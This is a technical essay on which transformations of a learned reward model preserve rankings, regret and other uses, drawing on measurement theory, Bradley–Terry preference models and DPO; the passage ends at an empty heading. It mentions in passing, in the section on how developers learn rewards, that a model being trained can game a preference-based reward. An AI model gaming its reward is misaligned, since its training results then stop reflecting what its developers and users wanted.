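# Which transformations of a learned reward preserve what matters for alignment

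## Learned reward functions and what they are used for

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step of behaviour or, for a chatbot, to each response to a prompt. A programmer can write the reward function for a board game by hand, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer, so developers learn it from data. The learned function is called a reward model, and it is usually a neural network trained on human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better.

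Suppose two reward models score the same response. One returns 2.0 and the other returns 7.5. What, if anything, do they disagree about?

Suppose two reward models score the same response 2.0 and 7.5. Those scores alone don't show whether the models disagree about which responses are better. Now suppose the first model scores a second response to the same prompt 1.0. If the second model scores it 6.5, both models put the original response ahead by one point, and the 5.5-point difference between them may only reflect a different choice of zero point. If the second model scores it 9.0, the two models rank the responses in opposite orders. If the second model scores it 2.5, they agree on the order, but one gap is five times the other. Whether that difference in gap size matters depends on how the scores will be used.

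Real reward models do this. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten of them in the same way on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs, then had all ten score one correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Across four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores for a single good response averaged more than 4, which is a typical spread of about two points. (The ten shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer, so fully separate models might well spread further.)

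Banerjee and colleagues tested whether the ten reward models differed only by a constant shift in their scores. They compared the models on the gap between a good and a bad response, which a constant shift can't change. The gaps also varied a lot, and they concluded that the models had learned different preferences. The gaps alone don't establish this, because the models could also differ in scale. If one model's scores were all exactly twice another's, their gaps would differ, but the two would agree on every ranking.

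Comparing rankings avoids both problems. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared a range of reward models this way and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.55 between pairs of them. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, so 0.55 means, ignoring ties, that two models order roughly 22% of pairs of items in opposite ways. Shifting or stretching a model's rewards cannot change their order, so these disagreements are real. Other differences between reward models reflect only offset or scale, and some terminology is needed to distinguish the two kinds.

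### Policies, returns and regret

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, whose parts can be shown with a small example. A delivery robot stands outside a building. This is its *state*, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The robot has two *actions*, taking the stairs or taking the ramp. The stairs take one time step, but the robot reaches the door with probability 0.8 and falls with probability 0.2. These are *transition probabilities*, the chances of each next state given the current state and action. The ramp is safe but takes two time steps, one to reach a landing and another to reach the door.

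In this example, the reward is 10 for arriving at the door, −5 for a fall and 0 for reaching the landing. The episode ends at the door or with a fall. The reward depends on the state, the action and the next state, written R(s, a, s'). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form. Many authors drop the next state, but keeping it allows two reward functions to differ in more ways, and several later results depend on this.

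A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards along one course of behaviour:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. Its *expected return*, J(π), is the average return over all the chance events in the policy and the environment. With γ = 0.9, three policies for the robot come out like this:

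| Policy | Expected return | Regret against the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ramp | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8 | 1 |
| Always the stairs | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 | 2 |

The order of the rows is the *policy ranking* that this reward produces in this environment. *Regret* is the expected return lost, under the true reward, by following one policy instead of a better one. A developer trains against the learned reward, but regret is defined by the true reward because that represents what people actually wanted. Nobody has the true reward function, so experimenters often substitute another reward model for it, as Banerjee and colleagues did when they tested their method.

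A language model that answers a prompt is a much simpler case. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action, after which the episode ends. The next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the response. The reward is for the complete response and there is no discounting, so the return is the response's score, and the model's expected return is its average score over prompts and responses.

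This one-step picture covers most work on reward models, but not everything that developers now train. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an openly documented recipe from Amazon with eight training stages. In three of them the model uses tools over many steps, so the robot example fits those stages better than the one-step picture does.

### How developers learn a reward

Learned reward functions are usually trained on pairwise preferences, where a person or another AI system sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Lambert says developers commonly train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting, though Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench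 2* that training for longer can help. The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model and depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

By 2026, developers seldom train on a learned reward alone. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, they generally prefer the program. Chang and colleagues order their training stages by how easily a model could game the reward, and they put the preference-based stage last because the risk is greatest there. That stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar split, with rule-based checkers for code and logic. For tasks without a checkable answer, a language model trained on preference pairs compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the resulting win rate serves as the reward.

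The older way to learn a reward function is from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, the developer watches an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "inherently ill-posed" because several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

More data would not fix this. If an expert in the robot example takes the ramp every time, the reward above fits that behavior, because 9 is more than 7. A reward of −500 for a fall also fits, as does a reward of 1,000 for the door. So does a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes every policy, including taking the ramp, equally good. More trips up the ramp would not rule out any of these rewards.

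Comparisons have a milder form of the same problem. If people judge without error, their comparisons reveal only the order of the options, and asking again produces the same answer. Skalse and colleagues show that if people err more often when two options are close in value, and do so according to a known formula, the frequency of errors gives information about the size of the gap. Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, though this relies heavily on people erring in just the assumed way. Even then, adding 5.5 to the score of every response leaves the gaps between responses unchanged, so no number of comparisons could detect it.

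A training run returns one reward function even when the data fit several. Which one it returns then depends on something other than the data, such as the random order of the training examples or an assumption the developer built in. For demonstrations, Yu and colleagues describe a common assumption that the expert picks courses of behaviour at random, with better ones exponentially more likely. Such assumptions make the problem solvable, but they don't add evidence about what the expert wanted.

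### What people do with a reward

Having several candidate reward functions is harmless if they all lead to the same result. Whether they do depends on how the reward is used, and the later sections test this for seven uses.

- Finding a best policy. The developer wants the policy with the highest expected return and nothing else. For the robot, any reward that puts the ramp first will do.

- Ranking policies. Training rarely reaches the very best policy, so it also matters how a reward orders the rest. Skalse and colleagues suggest for this reason that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

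- KL-regularised training. Here the developer maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback use this penalty as of 2026.

- Best-of-n. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. No weights change.

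- Filtering by a threshold. Developers keep the data that clear some cut-off and discard the rest. The cut-off may apply to a single score, or to the gap between two responses, as in the earlier work that *Beyond Correctness* (2025) surveys.

- Averaging several models. Banerjee and colleagues used the mean of their ten scores as the reward, and the spread among the ten as a warning sign.

- Use in a new environment. Developers learn the reward in one place, perhaps a simulator, and apply it in another.

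A learned reward can recommend the wrong behavior when it is reused in an environment with different transition probabilities. Suppose a robot can take a ramp worth 9, or stairs worth 10 if it arrives and less if it falls, for an average of 7. Replacing the stairs reward with a flat 7 for either outcome leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. But if a handrail is added and the robot never falls, the original reward favors the stairs, now worth 10, while the replacement still values them at 7 and favors the ramp. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from data that cannot detect such replacements may be essentially arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Fresh data can help, and *GRAM* (2025) lists further training on preferences from the new task among the standard applications of reward models.

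A reward model that works well for one purpose may not work well for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. In experiments, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can score highest on a benchmark and still train a chatbot badly if the reward model and the chatbot are built on language models from different families.

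For each use, we need to know which changes to the reward leave the result unchanged. Skalse and colleagues make this question precise. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate, and g(R) the result that somebody wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Both f and g can depend on the environment, so an answer for one building or set of prompts may not hold for another. The condition also assumes unlimited data and people who behave as the learning method supposes, so it describes what is possible in the best case.

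If the second model in the opening puzzle scores every response 5.5 higher than the first, the two models are interchangeable for best-of-n, because the same response ranks highest under both. But a filter that keeps only responses scoring above 5 would reject the puzzle's response under the first model, which scores it 2.0, and keep it under the second, which scores it 7.5.

Small details of a procedure can also determine whether a change to the reward affects the result. Lambert describes two ways to pick training examples from a table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. A developer can take the best response to each prompt, or the five best-scoring responses overall. In Lambert's example, the second method takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for the fifth prompt leaves the first method's choices unchanged, but the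 second method then takes two responses to the fifth prompt and drops the first prompt. The preference data could not have determined this shift, because it contains no comparisons between responses to different prompts.

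## Scale types and meaningful statements

The 0.3 in Lambert's example is like the zero of the Celsius scale. Someone had to choose where to put that zero, and no thermometer reading can show that the choice was wrong. Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent things in the world, and how much of any set of numbers is a free choice of this kind. Psychologists did much of the work, partly to defend their field. According to Luce and Suppes in *Representational Measurement Theory*, a number of physicists and philosophers had concluded by the 1940s that psychology could have no sound measurement at all.

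There is still little agreement on how to define measurement (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The best-developed account is the representational one, which *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) sets out as two problems.

### Representation and uniqueness

The *representation problem* is to show that numbers can mirror what people observe. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains it with a set of rigid rods. When two rods lie side by side with their left ends level, either one sticks out on the right or they match. A numerical representation assigns each rod x a number M(x) so that M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is not shorter than y. A *representation theorem* states conditions under which such numbers exist. For a finite set of rods and this one relation, it is enough that every pair of rods can be compared and that whenever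 x is not shorter than y and y is not shorter than z, x is not shorter than z.

Rods meet these conditions, but preferences may not. If a person prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward would need to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A reward model trained on those three judgements will still output three scores, so the scores don't show that the preferences had a consistent order.

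The *uniqueness problem* is to find out how much the observations determine the numbers. Suppose we assign the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to three rods, from shortest to longest. If we can only compare the rods side by side, 5, 6 and 100 would work equally well. Now suppose the short and middle rods, laid end to end, match the long one. If addition is to represent laying rods end to end, 5, 6 and 100 fail because 5 + 6 is not 100, but 2.54, 5.08 and 7.62 still work. With a rich enough set of rods, the only freedom left is to multiply every length by the same positive number, as in changing inches to centimetres. Narens and Luce (1986) call a complete description of this freedom a *uniqueness theorem*.

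Suppes and Zinnes express it with a function. Let f and g be two assignments of numbers that represent the same relations by the same arithmetic. Then for every object a,

g(a) = φ(f(a)),

where φ takes in a number and returns a number. The functions φ that can appear in this equation are the admissible transformations, and the class they form is the scale type.

### The scale types

Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) introduced the nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes also define absolute and difference scales.

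| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any increasing φ | Mohs hardness, which ranks minerals by which scratches which |
| Interval | φ(x) = αx + β, with α > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Difference | φ(x) = x + β | The logarithm of a weight |
| Ratio | φ(x) = αx, with α > 0 | Weight, length |
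| Absolute | φ(x) = x only | The number of people in a room |

The fewer transformations a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry. A geologist could replace the hardness values 1, 3, 5 and 7 with −5, 5, 289 and 993 without losing information, because a scratch test only shows which mineral is harder. A count, such as the number of people in a room, allows no transformation that changes its value.

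The difference scale, the least familiar of these, fixes the differences between values but not the zero. The logarithm of weight is an example. Changing from kilograms to grams multiplies every weight by 1,000, which adds log 1,000 to every logarithm and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Adding 5.5 to every score of a reward model has the same effect on the scores.

Infinitely many other scale types are possible. Suppes and Zinnes describe one called hyperordinal, whose transformations preserve both the order of the numbers and the order of the gaps between them. Turning 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 1, 2, 5 and 15 is admissible on such a scale. The scale would suit a person who can tell that A beats B by more than C beats D, but not how much more.

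Science nevertheless uses very few scale types, and a theorem Narens proved in *On the Scales of Measurement* may partly explain why. On a ratio scale, choosing the number for one object determines the numbers for all the others. An interval scale takes two choices, such as the numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water. Narens considered gap-free structures that put all their objects in a single order, where any n choices that respect the order are allowed and determine all the other numbers. In these structures, n cannot be more than 2.

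Suppes and Zinnes stress that numbers alone don't determine their scale type, because it also depends on the relations the numbers represent and on the arithmetic used to represent them. Lengths form an ordinal scale if they represent only side-by-side comparisons of rods, and a ratio scale if they also represent laying rods end to end.

Hand gives a stranger example, in which we combine two rods by joining them at a right angle and taking the rod that spans their open ends as the result. Rods of length 3 and 4 then combine to make a rod of length 5. The lengths don't add, but their squares do (9 + 16 = 25), so a ruler marked in squared lengths is a perfectly good ruler for this way of combining rods.

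Whether reward scores are ordinal or interval likewise depends on how they are used. In best-of-n, only the order of the responses to one prompt matters, so any transformation of the scores that preserves this order is harmless. In KL-regularised training, the scores are traded off against a penalty, so the sizes of the gaps between them also matter. Paired comparisons can also yield different scales, depending on the formula that links scores to choices.

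### When a statement is meaningful

Under Definition 33 in Suppes and Zinnes's chapter, a numerical statement is *meaningful* if and only if its truth value stays the same under every transformation admissible for the scale types of its measurements. A false statement is therefore meaningful if it stays false under all of these transformations.

Suppose yesterday's maximum temperature was 100°F and today's is 110°F, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. The statement that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's is therefore true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, so it fails the test for meaningfulness.

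Ratios of differences do better. Take three days with maxima of 60, 79 and 99°F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the days come out at 15.6, 26.1 and 37.2, and the ratio is again 0.95. If every temperature x becomes αx + β, the β drops out of each difference and the α drops out of the ratio:

[(αx₂ + β) − (αx₁ + β)] / [(αx₃ + β) − (αx₂ + β)] = (x₂ − x₁) / (x₃ − x₂).

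A forecaster could make the failed statement true by adding "in Fahrenheit", but it would then be partly a statement about Fahrenheit. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if the choice of scale were not arbitrary, some experiment on the weather could distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

Comparing two means matters for reward functions because a language model's expected return is its average score. The comparison is meaningful on an interval scale. If every score x becomes αx + β, with α positive, both means change in the same way, so the larger one stays larger.

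On an ordinal scale, comparing mean scores usually isn't meaningful, because a transformation that preserves the order of the scores can reverse the result. Suppose one chatbot's two responses score 1 and 9, and another's score 4 and 5. The means are 5 and 4.5, so the first chatbot is ahead. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four responses in the same order, but the means become 2 and about 2.12, so the second chatbot is ahead.

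Sometimes one group's mean stays higher than another's under every increasing transformation. Hand shows that this can happen only if the first group *stochastically dominates* the second, which means that for any cut-off, at least as large a share of the first group lies above it. With only a few categories, a researcher can test every way of assigning them numbers directly. Hand mentions a clinical trial that graded responses as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researcher need only fix "none" at 0 and "severe" at 1, then compare the means for every pair of values in between that keeps the two middle grades in order.

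Adding or averaging is not always safe on an interval scale. The statement 1 + 2 > 2 is true, but subtracting 1 from each of the three measurements gives 0 + 1 > 1, which is false, because the shift applies twice on the left side and once on the right. In a comparison of means, the shift changes both sides equally. Suppes and Zinnes conclude that we can't decide whether a scale permits an operation without looking at the whole statement it appears in. This matters later for shifts in reward, because a robot's return is a sum of rewards and its routes can differ in length.

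Definition 33 may also count too many statements as meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that one could well argue that invariance is necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient. In mechanics, for example, one might also want a statement to keep its truth value when we switch to coordinates moving at constant velocity. "The suitcase is at rest" has the same truth value in metres per second and miles per hour, but it is true for a passenger on a moving train and false for somebody on the platform.

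Hand discusses another possible requirement, that a meaningful relation be definable entirely from the observed relations among the objects. This is narrower than invariance but harder to make precise, and Hand keeps to invariance.

A statement about a reward can be meaningful and still leave open whether the reward reflects what people want. Suppose annotators always pick the longer of two responses. Every reward that represents their choices then scores longer responses higher. The statement that longer responses score higher is therefore meaningful, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted longer responses.

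### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens went further in 1951, using scale types to decide which statistical procedures were "permissible". He allowed medians but not means for ordinal data, for example. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, report that textbooks then printed charts for looking up the right test, often inside the back cover, and that some software made users declare a variable's scale type before analysing it. A later critique, Thomas's *Mathematization, Not Measurement* (2019), found Stevens's scales still in wide use.

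The best-known attack on this rule is a two-page story. In it, Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, imagined a retired professor who sells shirt numbers from a vending machine stocked with 100 quadrillion of them. The freshman team buys 1,600 and complains that they are too low. A statistician who lives across the street averages the numbers, which Stevens's rule forbids for mere labels. The mean of the whole stock is 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, and the freshmen's mean is 50.3. The difference, in standard errors, is

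(54.3 − 50.3) / (16.0 / √1600) = 10.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, shows that a gap that large has less than a 1% chance of arising by luck. The professor protests that nobody can do arithmetic on football numbers, and the statistician replies that what the numbers stand for doesn't affect the calculation. The professor then draws more than a billion samples from the reshuffled machine, and only two have means that far from 54.3, so the disputed arithmetic had given a sensible answer.

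Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) reply in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* that the statistician was asking whether somebody had biased the machine. They argue that the amount of bias lies on an interval scale, even though the numbers are nominal as labels for players.

The first half of that reply is enough to defeat the counterexample, and a small calculation supports it. Replacing every shirt number n with 99 − n makes no difference to telling players apart, but it changes the freshmen's mean to 48.7, compared with 44.7 for the whole stock, so their numbers are now too high. The freshmen were therefore complaining about the size of the numbers, which has no meaning on a purely nominal scale.

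Velleman and Wilkinson object instead to the idea that data come with a scale type attached. Their example is a raffle at a reception where guests got numbered tickets in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked whether her ticket matched, which treats 126 as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. One of the two authors held ticket 56 and realised he had come too early, which uses only the order.

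Some data fit none of Stevens's types. A percentage has a limit at both ends, so even a small shift can push it out of range. Some methods don't fit either. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. As it drops more of them, it moves from the mean, which Stevens allowed for interval data, to the median, which requires only ordered data.

These examples are stronger objections to Stevens's rule about statistics than to Suppes and Zinnes. The guests at the reception were using different relations among the tickets, and the scale type changed with the relation, as it should. Velleman and Wilkinson would also keep scale types, but they recommend analysing the data first and then checking whether the conclusion needs a scale that the data could plausibly have.

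Hand agrees that the rule should apply to the statements people make with statistics rather than to the statistics themselves, and credits Adams and colleagues (1965) with this shift. Anyone can calculate the mean of ordinal numbers, but problems arise when they say what it shows. The choice of scale also has to fit the question. If a farmer wants to know which of two diets produces heavier calves, comparing the average logarithm of their weights could give the wrong answer because, in a remark Hand quotes, "the farmers are not being paid by the log(kg)".

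Hand argues that the dispute has lasted so long because the two sides often hold different theories of measurement. On the *operational* theory, a quantity is whatever a specified procedure outputs. Suppose a geologist ranks ten rocks by hardness, numbers them 1 to 10, and grades every new rock against them. On the representational theory, the average grade of a pile of rocks is meaningless because the numbers represent only an order. On the operational theory, the average is acceptable because other geologists with the same ten rocks can reproduce it and use it to make predictions.

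A reward model fits the operational theory fairly well. Anyone with the same weights can reproduce its average score on a set of responses, and training uses the scores themselves. But a developer who says that the average shows what people prefer is making a representational claim, and must ask whether a different set of scores would represent the same preferences equally well. Hand also warns that even a precise, well-defined proxy can distort people's objectives once they use it for control, and gives school league tables as an example.

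### From scales to whole reward functions

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) sketches a programme for applying measurement theory to AI, where results from different evaluations often can't be compared. The programme would combine representational theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability), the methods physicists use to calibrate instruments, and the methods psychologists use to infer hidden traits.

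Perrier sorts some AI measurements by Stevens's scale types. A model's architecture is nominal, a leaderboard position is ordinal, a capability score inferred from test items might be interval, and training time, energy use and parameter count are ratio. Classing parameter count as ratio is debatable, since Suppes and Zinnes treat counting as an absolute scale. Perrier also recognises that the representation problem may have no solution for capability in general. If one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, a single scale may not exist.

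All of these types rely on a function φ from numbers to numbers. Rizza (2025), summarising Suppes and Zinnes's programme, likewise describes scale transformations as acting on the numerical side of the representation. This is too narrow for reward functions, because some transformations that preserve how a reward ranks policies change two equal rewards by different amounts, which no φ can do.

For example, replacing the delivery robot's stairs reward with a flat 7 left every policy's expected return unchanged as long as the chance of a fall stayed the same. But no φ can turn the original reward into the replacement. The original gives 10 for reaching the door by either route, so φ(10) would have to be 7 on the stairs and 10 on the ramp.

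Language models provide a simpler case. Write R(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and let c be any function of the prompt. Then consider

R'(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x).

Suppose a response about cooking and a response about coding both score 3 under R. If c is 0 for the cooking prompt and 4 for the coding prompt, they score 3 and 7 under R'. The differences between responses to the same prompt don't change, so best-of-n picks the same response as before, and the scores within one prompt form an ordinary difference scale. But no function of the score alone can turn 3 into both 3 and 7, so no classical scale type describes the scores across prompts.

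R' also leaves much more freedom than an interval scale, which has only two numbers to choose. R' has one for every prompt, so 50,000 prompts give 50,000 choices. This doesn't contradict Narens's limit of two, because that theorem applies to objects in a single order, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't order responses to different prompts.

Suppes and Zinnes's two problems still make sense here, even though the list of scale types doesn't cover this case. A developer can start with the relations that matter for a particular use, such as the order of the responses to each prompt or the ranking of all policies in one environment. The uniqueness problem is then to find every reward function that preserves those relations. An admissible transformation is any change from one of these functions to another, whether or not a single φ describes it. Definition 33 needs no other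 revision. For that use and environment, a statement about the reward is meaningful if it is true of all these functions or false of all of them.

Suppose only the gaps between responses to the same prompt matter, so c(x) can be any function of the prompt. A developer reports that a chatbot is better at cooking than at coding because its average score on cooking prompts is higher. That statement is not meaningful, since a different c could reverse it. Comparing two chatbots' average scores on the same prompts is meaningful if each prompt has the same weight for both, because each c(x) then adds the same amount to both averages and cancels in their difference.

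## What preference data fix about a reward model

In the cooking and coding example, the free constant c(x) came from an assumption about which differences matter. Preference data leave the same constant free, whether or not it matters, because of the formula that links scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

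P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ, applied to the difference between two rewards, equals 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. People then prefer B to A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and C to A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. We can also calculate the difference in rewards from the preferences. If 73% of people prefer B to A, the difference is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.73/0.27), which is about 1.

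Adding 5 to all three rewards changes none of these probabilities. Doubling the rewards does change them, because the gaps become 2 and 4 and the probabilities rise to 0.88 and 0.98. We can therefore use votes to distinguish rewards of 0, 1, 2 from rewards of 0, 2, 4, but only if we already know how noisy people's choices are. A more general version of the formula divides the gap by a temperature τ, and a higher τ moves every probability closer to 0.5. Doubling both the rewards and τ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

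This problem arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), where the reward weights several component scores. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability, so the method requires the weights to add up to 1. With varied enough comparisons, this requirement leaves only one solution. It sets the reward's unit by convention and adds no evidence about people.

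Standard reward-model training fixes τ at 1, which puts the scores for one prompt on a difference scale. If τ is free, they are on an interval scale.

### The same votes on four scales

Suppes and Zinnes show that even this depends on a choice of formula. They begin with the condition that vote shares must meet for any Bradley–Terry representation to exist, which is that odds multiply. In the example, the odds of B over A are 2.72 and the odds of C over B are 2.72, so the odds of C over A must be 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39, and they are. Whenever the condition holds, several formulas reproduce the same votes exactly:

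| Scale type | P(A over B) | Numbers for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))) | 0, 1, 2 |
| Ratio | v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)) | 1, 2.72, 7.39 |
| Log-interval | v(A)^k / (v(A)^k + v(B)^k), for any k > 0 | 1, 7.39, 54.6 (with k = ½) |
| Interval | (v(A) + k) / (v(A) + v(B) + 2k), for any k > 0 | 0, 1.72, 6.39 (with k = 1) |

The admissible transformations of a log-interval scale are φ(x) = αx^β, with α and β positive. Taking logarithms turns such a scale into an interval scale, which is how the logistic reward with a free temperature arises.

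Suppes and Zinnes think the choice among these formulas can rest "only on considerations of computational convenience". But they object to adding a parameter such as k without a strong psychological reason, since one could go on adding parameters endlessly.

The interval scale in the last row differs from the logistic reward with free temperature. On the logistic scale, C is as far above B as B is above A. In the last row, C is 4.67 above B and B is 1.72 above A. Every admissible transformation of either scale preserves that scale's answer, so "the two gaps are equal" is meaningful on both scales but true only on the logistic one. A developer who calls two gaps in reward equal is saying that the log odds of people's choices are equal. The votes don't show whether the two improvements are equally valuable.

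### A free constant for every prompt

So far, all the responses answered one prompt. With many prompts, the comparisons form a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison is an arrow from the loser to the winner. *ResponseRank* (2025), which describes a method for learning preference strength, restates a classical result about such graphs. For a fixed set of items, votes determine the Bradley–Terry scores up to a single additive constant if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from any point to any other.

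Preference data can fail to determine the reward gap between two groups of responses in two ways. If one group wins every comparison against the other, widening the gap always improves the fit, so no finite gap is best. If nobody compares the two groups, adding a constant to every reward in one of them leaves the fit unchanged. Nearly all preference data for language models have this second problem, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The comparison graph therefore splits into a separate component for each prompt x, and the rewards in that component can all shift by their own constant f(x).

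More training of the same kind cannot remove these constants. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding f(x) to the scores changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the accuracy on pairs. The constant can depend on anything that the responses to a prompt have in common. Depending on f, differences between prompts can account for anywhere from zero to just under 100% of the variation in a model's scores.

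*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". It recommends evaluating one by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces. Accuracy on pairs and the calibration of pairwise probabilities do not depend on f(x). Behaviour can depend on it, but only in uses that compare scores across prompts.

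The constants are harmless for one important use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Its first lemma is that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, both under Bradley–Terry and under a generalisation to rankings of several responses. The second is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy in KL-regularised training. For a given prompt x, adding f(x) to the reward changes the expected reward by the same amount under every policy and leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the optimal policy stays the same.

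DPO then picks one reward from each class. If π is the trained policy and π_ref the starting policy, the implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 1. Rewards of 0 and 1 lead to an optimal policy with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73, so the implicit rewards are log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62 and log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38. Rewards of 5 and 6 lead to the same policy and the same implicit rewards. The implicit rewards still differ by 1, but a value of 0 now means that training left the response's probability unchanged. That zero depends on the starting policy, so it can't serve as a standard of quality.

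The second lemma applies only to the optimum. According to the same paper, a poorly chosen constant can give the training signal high variance and make learning unstable before the policy reaches that optimum.

A developer who needs the constants must collect another kind of data, and *Poolwise* shows that absolute ratings would help. A model trained to predict ratings is penalised for any shift away from them, so training pulls each prompt's constant towards that prompt's average rating. The constants are then only as reliable as the raters are consistent across prompts. If raters mark code more harshly than recipes, the constants for code prompts will be too low relative to those for recipes.

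### Why mistakes carry information

If people make fewer errors when the gap in reward between two options is larger, their error rate shows how large the gap is, which error-free choices would not. Skalse and colleagues prove how much about the reward can be determined from such errors in environments with many steps.

In their Theorem 3.8, people compare fragments of behaviour of any length, including an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. Comparing one step with the empty fragment gives the reward of that step directly. If p is the probability that people prefer the step to nothing, then

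R(s, a, s') = τ log(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose τ is 5, and the delivery robot's reward is 10 for arriving at the door and −5 for falling. Arriving is then preferred to nothing with probability σ(10/5) = 0.88, and falling with probability σ(−5/5) = 0.27. Putting those probabilities into the formula recovers the rewards, 10 and −5. These data determine the reward of every possible step and leave only the rewards of impossible steps undetermined.

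Theorem 3.9 covers comparisons of complete trajectories, each beginning at a starting state. None of these trajectories is empty, so adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the comparisons. Potential shaping can also move reward between steps, as long as the potential has the same value at every starting state. The comparisons don't constrain the rewards of steps that can't be reached from a starting state.

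There is one constant, instead of one per starting state, because the theorem allows comparisons between trajectories that start in different places. A prompt is also a starting state, so if annotators compared answers about cooking with answers about coding, the separate constants would merge into one, though it is hard to say what such a comparison would mean. The empty fragment raises a similar worry. Asking whether a fall is better than nothing is an absolute judgement in the form of a comparison, and this judgement fixes the zero.

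Both theorems take τ as known. If it isn't, every reward can also be multiplied by a positive number.

Both also depend on people erring in exactly the assumed way, which is hard to check. An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic. Suppose 73.1% of people prefer B to A, and 73.1% prefer C to B. The logistic curve predicts that 88.1% will prefer C to A, and the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Even someone who knew the first two shares exactly would need about 4,000 votes on the third pair to tell which prediction is right. The curves differ a lot for lopsided votes, however. A 99.9% vote implies a reward gap 6.9 times the gap between A and B on the logistic curve, and 5.0 times on the normal curve.

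Suppes and Zinnes also describe a weaker assumption that covers both curves: a larger gap always produces a larger majority. The votes then determine the order of the gaps. With a rich enough set of items, that order is still enough for an interval scale, but with only a handful of responses, a much wider range of rewards fits the same order.

### When people disagree

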